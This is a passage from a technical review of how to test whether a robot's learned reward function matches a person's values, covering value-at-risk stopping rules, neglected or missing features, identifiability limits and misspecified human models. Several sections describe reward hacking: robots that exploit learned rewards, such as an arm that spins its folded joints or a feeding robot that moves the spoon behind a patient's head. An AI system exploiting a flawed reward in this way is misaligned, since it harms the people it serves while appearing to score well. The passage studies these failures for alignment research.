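The simulated person also had low trust in an adviser that shared their values, so trust would be an unreliable test of alignment. Suppose both have a health weight of 0.9 at a site with a 30% chance of a gunman. The penalty is 1 for sending in the armoured robot and 2.7 on average for skipping it, so the adviser correctly recommends sending it. But 70% of such sites have no gunman, so the precaution only wastes time there. The simulated person judges advice by how it turned out, and so counts it as bad 70% of the time.

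Bhat and colleagues also question whether a robot should always match one person's values, since those values may not be the best for the team's task.

### Recent studies with chat programs

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the scouts' design, in which people and robots estimate each other's values and the right answer is known. The closest recent studies with people involve chatbots. *AI and My Values* (2026) examines how people perceive an AI's ability to infer and represent their values from casual conversation. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) uses the term "bidirectional value alignment" for a study of this kind, in which the AI describes a person's values and the person accepts, revises or rejects the description.

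In that study, the AI also played characters based on participants' chats. The characters' answers to personalised questions matched the participants' values 77% of the time, against 25% for contrasting "anti-personas". By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, though they distinguished between understanding values and having them. The study dealt with participants' own values, which were much broader than the scout experiment's four goals on a map. But the AI could be judged only by the participants' own opinions of what it said about them. The scout experiment had a record of the scouts' actual weights, so it could show that commanders without explanations misjudged the scouts.

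## Judging from demonstrations whether the robot has learned enough

The 2021 test compares a robot with a person's reward function or stated preferences, but someone who teaches by demonstration may have supplied neither. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) have the robot use the demonstrations so far to estimate how badly its policy could do under the person's true reward function. If the possible loss is too large, the robot asks for another demonstration. Otherwise it tells the person to stop. The person no longer has to judge whether the robot has learned enough, which people often get wrong, but the robot is then assessing its own learning.

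### Bounding an unknown loss

A robot can't calculate its loss under a reward function it doesn't know. It can, however, calculate its loss under many reward functions that might explain the demonstrations, and see how often the loss is large:

1. Collect a demonstration, and use the noisily rational model to update the probability of each reward function.
2. Draw a sample of reward functions, in which more probable ones come up more often. Adopt the policy that is best under the most probable one.
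3. Calculate what this policy would lose under each reward function in the sample.
4. Sort the losses and find a high quantile, such as the loss that 95% of them fall below.
5. Stop if this figure is below a threshold ε. If not, go back to step 1.

The figure in step 4 is the value-at-risk, a term from finance. A loss in raw reward would depend on the scale of the weights, so Trinh and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best policy and one that moves at random:

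$$\text{loss}(R) = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{random}}}$$

A loss of 0 means the robot's policy π is as good as the best one, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than moving at random.

Suppose a robot has seen the person walk from the bottom left square of the island to the goal. On the bottom middle square, the person could have gone up through the water in the same number of steps but didn't, so water is probably worse than path. The robot can't tell how much worse. Its best guess is a water weight of −20, so it plans to take the dry route from the start square. To keep the example small, assume that the robot already knows the other two weights and that the task always begins at the start. The robot draws 20 possible water weights. Thirteen are below −11.26, which makes the dry route the best one and the loss zero. Under the other seven, the robot should have waded:

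| Sampled water weight | −11 | −10 | −9 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from taking the dry route | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

At a water weight of −5, for instance, the wet route is worth 35.0, the dry route 29.4 and moving at random 13.5, so the loss is (35.0 − 29.4)/(35.0 − 13.5) = 0.26. The estimated 95% quantile is the 19th of the 20 sorted losses, 0.35. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the robot asks for another demonstration. If it used the 90% quantile, the estimate would be 0.26 and it would stop.

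Twenty samples are too few to rely on, though. The chance that all 20 fall below the true 95% quantile is 0.95^20, or 36%, so even the largest loss in the sample is an upper bound with only 64% confidence. Trinh and colleagues require 95% confidence, and get it by moving further up the sorted list:

| Quantile | Estimate from the 20 losses | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.26 |
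| 80% | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 85% | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.26 | needs more samples |
| 95% | 0.35 | needs more samples |

Bounding the 95% quantile takes at least 59 samples, and bounding the 99% quantile takes 299. Drawing more samples takes computing time but no effort from the person, so the robot can draw more. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but the program draws them by a random walk, in which each list of weights is a small change to the one before. As a result, 59 samples from the walk are equivalent to fewer than 59 independent ones.

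Drawing more samples measures the robot's uncertainty more precisely, but reducing that uncertainty requires another demonstration. A good one can reduce it a lot. Suppose the person now begins at the start square and takes the dry route. With β = 0.5, someone with a water weight of −3 would take that route only about 2% of the time, so this demonstration nearly rules out the two sampled weights with losses above 0.3.

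### Where the bound came from, and what it leaves out

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the value-at-risk bound for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their example was a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and must estimate how far its policy might fall short before anyone uses it. Earlier guarantees were too loose. On 9 × 9 grids where no policy could lose more than 10, one earlier guarantee gave a limit of about 143 after a single demonstration. The new bound averaged 0.94, and the older guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get that low. The new bound can be wrong, though in these experiments the 95% version was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time.

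Brown and Niekum also used the bound to rank three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler method compared how often each policy and the demonstrator were in each lane or in a collision. It ranked the safe policy last because that policy drove in the right-hand lane more than in the others, while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random.

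A quantile puts no limit on the losses above it. If the largest loss in the island example were 4 instead of 0.40, the estimated 95% quantile would still be 0.35. Brown and Niekum point out that the same method could use other measures of risk, including conditional value-at-risk, which averages the losses beyond the quantile.

The loss also averages over the places where the task might begin, whereas the 2021 definition of alignment uses the worst state. If the task is equally likely to begin on any of the five squares before the goal, the robot with a water weight of −10 has a normalised loss of 0.13 under the person's exact weights. It would meet a threshold of 0.2, even though it wades when it begins at the start square.

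### Simulations and a user study

Trinh and colleagues tried the method on four simulated tasks: a grid, a road with traffic, a moon landing and a route around a pit of lava. They compared it with two simple stopping rules. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets aside one out of every few demonstrations and stops when the policy matches all the ones set aside.

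They scored each method by how well it avoided stopping too early (a false positive) and continuing when the policy was already good enough (a false negative). A score of 1 means no errors. On the grid and the road, the value-at-risk method scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. Across all tasks, it scored significantly higher than the rule that waits for the policy to settle, which can stop early when several similar demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. The value-at-risk method did not score significantly higher than the rule with set-aside demonstrations, but it needed significantly fewer demonstrations. To reach a threshold of 0.1, two older theoretical bounds would have required 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations.

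The method also tolerated some bad demonstrations. False positives stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught the robot on the grid and the road. On the grid they mostly worked from a reward function shown on the screen, and on the road they wrote their own. They demonstrated one action at a time until the robot told them to stop, then rated its policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which stopping rule it had used. The threshold was 0.3.

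| Stopping rule | Grid: states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Road: states demonstrated | Road: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Policy has settled | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
| Agrees with set-aside demonstrations | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

The reductions in demonstrations are statistically significant, but the differences in ratings are not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative states. People also made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations on the grid and 8% on the road, where they broke rules they had written themselves. The ratings are weak evidence that the robot stopped at the right time, because a person reviewing a policy can miss the one state where it goes wrong.

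### Choosing where to ask

The robot can also use the bound to decide which demonstration to ask for. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot calculate the value-at-risk for each state and ask what to do in the state where it is highest. In their example, a person places a vase in the centre of a table. The person might want it in the centre, anywhere on the table or above a cup, and a well-chosen second request can distinguish between these explanations. When Trinh and colleagues added this way of choosing demonstrations to their method on the grid and the road, the robot needed about 13% fewer states, with no loss of accuracy.

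The state with the highest risk isn't always the best one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two choices in a row. The two actions are worth 2 and −2 in the first state and 10 and −10 in the second, but the robot doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, it could lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 by guessing wrong from the first state onward and 20 from the second, so if it chooses by highest risk, it asks about the first. If the task is equally likely to begin in either state, a reliable answer about the first reduces the average loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while one about the second would reduce it to 1.

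Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the demonstration expected to give the most information about where the robot's policy is wrong. They prove the first upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations such a method needs from a noisily rational demonstrator. The limit is very loose. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for a 90% chance that the loss is below 0.1. In their simulation on a grid of that size, a variant of the method reached this standard within 50 single-action answers. On a smaller grid where the task could begin anywhere, the value-at-risk method did about as well as theirs, and they call it a strong option despite the counterexample.

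### When the robot's confidence is misplaced

"A 95% chance that the loss is below 0.3" means 95% according to the robot's own model. The figure is reliable only if the robot's hypothesis space includes the person's true reward function and the robot has the right model of how people choose, including the right value of β. Bajgar and colleagues' proof needs the same two assumptions.

The coffee-carrying robot can satisfy the first condition and still be badly overconfident. In the first section, a person who valued the wide route around the laptop 0.2 more than the close one took it 69% of the time, with β = 4. Suppose a person has that same preference but is busy keeping the cup upright, and so takes the wide route in 20 of 40 demonstrations and the close route in the rest. A robot that began with even odds between this preference and no preference will assign a 96% probability to the laptop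 making no difference, and so to passing close to it losing nothing. Because this is above 95%, the robot tells the person to stop demonstrating. More demonstrations with the same even split would raise the probability further.

### Detecting neglected features

Merker and colleagues designed the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* for this situation. A person who attends to a feature tends to keep it steady from one demonstration to the next. When a feature varies widely, the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on it, to find out whether the person neglected it or doesn't care about it.

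The robot first has to decide how much variation in a feature counts as large, since ten centimetres may be normal for the distance to a laptop but very large for the height above a table. Merker and colleagues simulate people who attend to different subsets of the features. For each feature, they record how much it varies over ten demonstrations when the simulated person attends to it and when they don't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with both records and calculates, for every subset of features, the probability that the person neglected exactly that subset.

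The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Four features have 16 subsets, eight have 256 and twenty have over a million. To limit the number, a language model first discards features it classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot will then never ask about a discarded feature, even if this person cares about it. The robot may not need to search every subset, because the calculation treats the variation in each feature as independent of the rest. If all subsets are equally likely beforehand, the robot can decide about each feature separately and reach the same answer. It needs the full search only if neglecting one feature makes it more or less likely that the person neglected another.

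The robot then names the neglected features in a fixed sentence, saying for instance that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. REVEALE's robot, by contrast, explains what it has already learned. The learning program then combines the old and new demonstrations but gives each feature a different β in each set. For the laptop, β is low in the old demonstrations and high in the new ones. The reverse is true for the other features, because a person concentrating on the laptop may get careless about the rest.

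In simulation, the robot had ten initial demonstrations and could ask for up to five more. This method did better than asking about features at random, whichever of the four features the simulated person had neglected.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions for two tasks, one in which the robot had learned too little about the laptop and one in which it had learned too little about people. The learning program combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. The researchers then took the trajectories that the learned reward function rated highest and scored their true reward from 0 for the worst available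 trajectory to 1 for the best.

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| The robot named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but a gain of 0.021 is only about 2% of the scale. Without an explanation, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward function slightly worse. Participants who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had wrong.

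By design, the explanation always named the right feature. The study therefore tests whether a correct request helps people teach, not whether the robot can work out what a real person has neglected.

Most of the benefit came from how the learning program used the demonstrations. When it gave all the features the same β, the result with explanations was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When it used the separate values of β in every condition, the three conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that those values are justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. This is reasonable, but then the explanation helped mainly by telling the robot how to interpret the demonstrations. There is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves taught more about the named feature.

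One reason may be that the request was ambiguous. Some participants responded to the robot's uncertainty about the laptop by keeping as far from the laptop as possible. Others showed the robot a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than they had been without the explanation. Participants also varied more on the features that the robot hadn't named, as expected with this method. Explanations did not significantly reduce the workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

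### Asking for a choice instead of another demonstration

A person who struggled to control the distance to the laptop the first time may struggle again. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore have the robot show the person two trajectories and ask which they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of trajectories it expects to learn the most from, usually one that differs on a neglected feature.

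In simulation, this improved the normalised reward by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method that started from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and an explanation naming the neglected feature each improved the result significantly, and using both worked better than using either alone. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, while those in the earlier study rated guiding an arm by hand at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

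When all of a person's attention is directed to one feature, such as the laptop, their answers show how they feel about it but not how much it matters compared with other features, such as keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

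A wrong diagnosis also does damage. If the robot decides that the person neglected a feature they demonstrated well, it discards what it learned about that feature and has to ask about it again. The researchers saw this in simulation, but in this study, as in the other, they gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so neither study shows how people respond when the robot names the wrong one.

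## How guarantees weaken as the set of possible reward functions grows

Each test's guarantee covers only the reward functions in its hypothesis space. A tester can enlarge that space by adding features, letting each state have any reward, or allowing for people who choose in unknown ways. If the list of features is complete, adding features only makes the test longer. The other two changes weaken the guarantee.

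### More features, longer tests

In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, where every state has a single best action, the exact test of 2021 starts with one inequality for each action that isn't the best:

$$|S| \times (|A| - 1)$$

A 10 × 10 grid with four actions gives 300 inequalities. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how many of the inequalities are redundant. Brown and colleagues found that the tests on their random grids got longer as they added features.

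On the six-square island, for example, all four path squares have so far had the same weight. If each of the six squares has its own weight, removing one duplicate and two rows that follow from the others leaves four of the original seven rows, instead of two. Three of those four compare continuing towards the goal with turning back, each from a different square. These three were multiples of one another when all path squares had the same weight. Now a robot might turn back for one path square and not for another, so the tester has to check all three comparisons.

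A robot that agrees with the person about everything except the bottom left square, which it values at +10, would answer both of the original questions correctly. It goes around the water, and from the bottom right square it prefers stepping up to the goal over going back. But from the bottom middle square it turns back and then steps on and off the bottom left square forever, which leaves the person 48.6 worse off. Either of the two added rows is enough to detect this error.

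The number of extra queries depends on the tester's access to the robot. Reading the weights still takes one query. Asking for rewards takes six queries on the island instead of three, and asking for preferences takes four instead of two. The number of features can also rise quickly if they interact, for example if the distance to the laptop matters more when the cup is tilted. A tester can cover such cases by adding the square of each feature and the product of each pair as new features. The four features of the coffee task then become 14, and twenty features become 230.

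### A feature that is missing from the test

In the path-and-water example, the person assigns −1 to each path cell and −10 to each water cell. Suppose they also dislike passing near other people and would assign −20 to each cell beside a bystander. None of the options in the test includes such a cell:

| Decision | Path | Water | Beside a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around or through | 4 | −1 | 0 |
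| Short or long | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros, so a robot can pass the test with any weight on that feature. Suppose a robot with a weight of 0 passes and moves to a new environment, where it can take either three path cells or one path cell beside a bystander. It values these routes at −3 and −1, so it takes the single cell. The person values them at −3 and −21, so the robot's choice is 18 worse for the person than the longer route.

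A tester who knows that bystanders matter can prevent this by adding an environment with a bystander in it. The new choice gives the row (2, 0, −1), on which the robot scores −2 and fails. If the feature is also missing from the tester's list, the same choice gives the row (2, 0), which contradicts the row (−2, 0) from the original test. The 2021 procedure for people with implicit values would treat the person's answer as a careless mistake and drop it. This filter protects good robots from human errors, but it can also discard the evidence that a feature is missing.

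An incomplete reward function can lead a robot to harm the person, rather than only help less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls an imperfect reward function unhackable if a robot that earns more of it can never earn less of the true reward, and shows that leaving terms out usually doesn't produce such a function. In the bystander example, taking the single cell raises the reward that the robot counts from −3 to −1 but lowers the person's from −3 to −21.

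Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the effect of a missing feature. In their simulation, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and a neural network learns the reward function from comparisons between trajectories. When the network had all the relevant information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the network couldn't observe the food, the robot succeeded only 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the network learning the wrong reward, not from the robot being unable to do the task without seeing the food.

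### Noticing that something is missing

Bobu and colleagues' 2020 method estimates the weights together with β, a number for how rational the person appears. Suppose a person chooses ten times between a short route of one path cell and a long route of three, and a bystander is standing on the short route five of those times. The person takes the long route those five times and the short route otherwise. A robot without the bystander feature sees the same choice made ten times, with each route taken five times. Its best fit is β = 0, meaning the person picks at random, which gives the ten choices a probability of about 0.1%. With the bystander feature included and β = 1, their probability is 53%.

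*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes an earlier method in which the robot learns less from corrections that seem less rational. The method significantly reduced unintended learning when a correction was unrelated to the robot's features, and preserved performance when it was related. A tester could treat a low β, the robot's estimate of how rational a correction is, as a warning that passing the test is only weak evidence that the robot's objective matches the human's values.

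A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a person who really is careless also produces one. The method also can't detect a missing feature until it has influenced the person's behaviour. If no bystander appears while the person is teaching, their choices fit the robot's features perfectly and β looks normal.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their test assumes shared features, but replied that robots can detect missing features in this way and ask people about them. The 2018 work had already called for robots that identify which feature is missing, as well as notice that one is. It warned that a single correction is very little evidence when so many features could be missing. If a robot learns a new feature, its earlier pass no longer applies. The test gains a column of zeros for that feature, and the tester has to find out the person's weight for it and add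 environments where it matters.

### When every state can have its own reward

Without features, the reward in one state reveals nothing about the reward in another. Suppose a test consists of a finite set of trajectories and none of them visits some state s\*. Take a robot whose reward function R′ equals the person's R everywhere except at s\*. For every trajectory in the test,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R'(s_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

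because s\* never appears in either sum. The robot therefore gives the right answer to every question about these trajectories, whatever reward it assigns to s\*. On a 10 × 10 grid, ten trajectories of eight squares each miss at least 20 squares. If the robot assigns 1,000 to one of those, it will head straight there after passing the test. With the three features of the island, this couldn't happen, because the unvisited square would be path, water or goal like the rest.

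This is consistent with the theorem that two test environments are enough for any reward function over the states, because in that test the tester checks what the robot would do in every state except the best and the worst. If the tester left out even one of those states in both environments, the robot's reward there could again be anything.

No finite test can include every state of a robot arm, so the tester needs an assumption that relates untested states to tested ones. The tester can assume that states share features, or that the reward changes only slowly from one position to the next, so that a test at one point also covers the points around it. Under the second assumption, testing a cubic metre at two-centimetre intervals takes 125,000 points, before counting the ways of tilting the cup.

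### What unlimited evidence can and can't settle

Asking more questions of the same kind may not help either. In their 2022 work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and ask what a learner would still not know after unlimited data. The answer depends on the kind of data:

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What remains open |
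|---|---|
| Trajectories of a person who always acts optimally | nearly everything about the states the person never visits |
| Trajectories of a noisily rational person | potential shaping, steps that can't be reached, and how an action's reward divides between its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | steps that can't be reached, and potential shaping that is equal at every starting state |
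| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | only steps that can't happen |
| Perfect comparisons of fragments | steps that can't happen, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything but their order |

The noisy rows assume that the learner knows β. A noisily rational person has some chance of taking every action, so they eventually visit every state they can reach. On the island, an optimal person who always begins at the start square never enters the water. Their behaviour is consistent with an enormous reward for being in the water, as long as the step into it carries a large enough penalty to keep them out. A robot that learned this reward function would behave well until a task began in the water.

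Knowing only the order of the rewards can be enough if every action's outcome is certain, but not if outcomes are random. Suppose a person values outcomes A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0. They would rather have B for certain than a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5 on average. A robot that values them at 10, 1 and 0 ranks them in the same order but would take the coin toss.

Combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something that the other doesn't. But in a single environment, most kinds leave much the same ambiguity, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Apart from perfect comparisons, nearly all the kinds of evidence they examined are enough to find an optimal policy there.

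### Neural networks that predict preferences and still fail

Neural networks fall between a short list of features and a separate reward for every state, because they can represent almost any reward function but tend to give similar states similar rewards. Researchers usually check a network by holding back some of the person's comparisons and seeing how many it predicts correctly. Tien and colleagues tested whether a high score on this check leads to good behaviour.

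The experiments used three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, a program with a known reward function compared 52,326 pairs of trajectories, so the data contained no human mistakes. A network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and a robot then trained on that function for a million steps. The check used 1,770 comparisons between 60 new trajectories.

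| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reward functions were at fault, not the training that followed. The learned function for scratching scored the robot's useless flailing at 16.6 and the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward at only 10.3. The true function scored them at −47 and 248, respectively.

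The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In the training data, nearly every spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both measures rank spoon positions the same way from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth up to the mouth itself. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the signed difference is −10, which the network rates as even better, so the robot tries to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The held-back comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data and almost never included a spoon behind the mouth.

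A preference test made of similar questions would miss the problem too. If a tester drew six comparisons at random from the same source and required all six answers to be right, the three reward functions would pass with probabilities of 81%, 86% and 64%. Brown and colleagues chose their six driving questions to be informative, but the method for choosing them relies on the reward being a weighted sum.

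Tien and colleagues varied several conditions to see what made the failures worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In the reaching task, the network could also see the arm's joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. Fast movement happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the robot exploited this by folding its arm and spinning. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved its performance drastically.
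- **Noisy comparisons.** When the simulated person made mistakes, the robot did much worse although the prediction score stayed high. Some networks that scored 99.5% produced worse robots than others that scored 98.5%.
- **Size.** A larger network did not necessarily produce a better robot.

They also measured the EPIC distance from the learned reward functions to the true one. The functions learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true function than those learned from perfect comparisons on steps from the training data, but further from it on the steps that robots took after training. The "mirage" reward function that Gleave and colleagues designed to fool EPIC had the same property, but here it arose without anyone designing it.

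Adding a penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse. In the scratching task, more data, a larger network, perfect comparisons and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This supports Brown and colleagues' reply about missing features, since it suggests that a person may help more by naming the right feature than by making thousands more comparisons.

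Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem, so the tasks don't show how common such failures are. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found related failures when they reused learned reward functions to train new policies from scratch. A robot's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward function it trained alongside is right.

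### When the way a person chooses is unknown

The results so far assume that the person is optimal or noisily rational, but people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. A robot that assumes noisy rationality cannot reach that conclusion, and might instead infer that the student likes losing sleep and missing the deadline.

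Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine a person's reward function. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy p(R). Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy.

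Someone who takes the dry route on the island could fit any of these descriptions:

| Rewards | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| −1 for path, −50 for water, 50 for the goal | the highest total |
| 1 for path, 50 for water, −50 for the goal | the lowest total |
| 0 everywhere | the dry route, whatever the rewards |
| 1 for each step the person in fact takes, 0 for any other | the highest immediate reward |

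The second description is the most troubling. Reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the person's behaviour the same in every environment, so Amin and Singh's method of changing the environment can't rule this description out. A robot that accepted it and then planned well would wade in and out of the water forever, which is the worst thing it could do for the person.

Hedging between R and −R doesn't help much. For any policy, the loss under R and the loss under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the losses is half that gap or more. From the start square of the island, the best policy earns 29.4 and the worst about −242. Any policy therefore loses at least about 136 under the person's rewards or under their opposite.

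When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the rewards and the planner. The last two descriptions in the table take hardly more code than a list of what the person does, and the second takes only two minus signs more than the first. An accurate description of a real person would be much longer, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. In one study they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simplicity favours the empty explanations and doesn't distinguish the person's values from their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part about opposites, given a reasonable programming language, but they only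 conjecture that accurate descriptions are complex, and support this with informal arguments.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation, and that a robot would need some of the same ones. They call these "normative assumptions", and noisy rationality is an example.

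For testing, the argument matters most when the person's values are implicit. When the person has stated a reward function, as in the exact test, the tester doesn't have to infer one. The argument also matters less when the tester is inferring the robot's values. A robot that minimises the opposite of the person's rewards does what the person wants in every environment, and the 2021 definition of alignment depends only on what the robot does.

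### How wrong the model of a person can be

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network's plans were less accurate than an exact algorithm's, and this worsened the inferences far more than learning the planner improved them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, robots would need a middle ground between learning people's biases from data and using what is already known about them.

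*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a robot with a correct model of a person's bias can learn more from that person than from a rational one. For example, a rational person on the island takes the same dry route whether they assign −20 or −50 to water. An irrational person who stays one square further from the water for every 10 points they dislike it would keep two squares away in the first case and five in the second, so their route reveals the weight. The paper also finds that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from them.

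The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward function, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. Some of these mistakes do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure about the options can err in the safer direction.

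No model of a person will be perfect, so a tester needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that they usually do, but that they can also cause large ones.

The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the person, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of weights. The proof constructs a person who deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

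The positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option keeps rising, a choice that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. If the assumption holds with strength c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person} \,\Vert\, \text{model})\big]$$

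Here θ\* is the person's weights and θ̃ is the inferred weights. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged here over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the limit.

The limit can still be too loose for a test. Suppose c = 0.5 and the model predicts that the person will take a wide route around the laptop 69% of the time, when the person actually takes it 60% of the time. If every choice is like this one, the divergence is about 0.018, so the squared error is at most 0.072 on average and the weights are off by at most about 0.27. For linear rewards with feature lists of length 1 or less, the lemma behind the two-environment test then limits the loss to 5.4 at γ = 0.9, out of a largest possible total of 10 if rewards run from 0 to 1. To guarantee an average loss below 0.5, the model's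 predictions would have to be within about one percentage point of the person's actual rate.

In practice, small errors may do less harm than this worst case allows. Hong and colleagues simulated several biases on grids and in a moon-landing game, and derived another from real people's demonstrations. In each case, a slightly wrong model led to only slightly wrong rewards. But the theorem assumes that the data would identify a single reward function if the model were right, which leaves out the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe. It also assumes log-concavity, which fails in some simple navigation tasks.

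### Limits published in 2026

Several works from 2026 extend these limits from reward functions to AI systems in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that any verifier that judges a system by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs can give the same verdict to two systems that behave identically on those inputs, even though one has the desired property and the other violates it on some other input. This is the argument about the unvisited state, applied to programs instead of rewards. It is consistent with the two-environment theorem, where the number of states is finite and the tester asks about nearly all of them. But it shows that the theorem can't extend to a robot that may face unlimited kinds of situation, unless the tester also assumes something about how the robot's behaviour in one situation relates to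 its behaviour in others.

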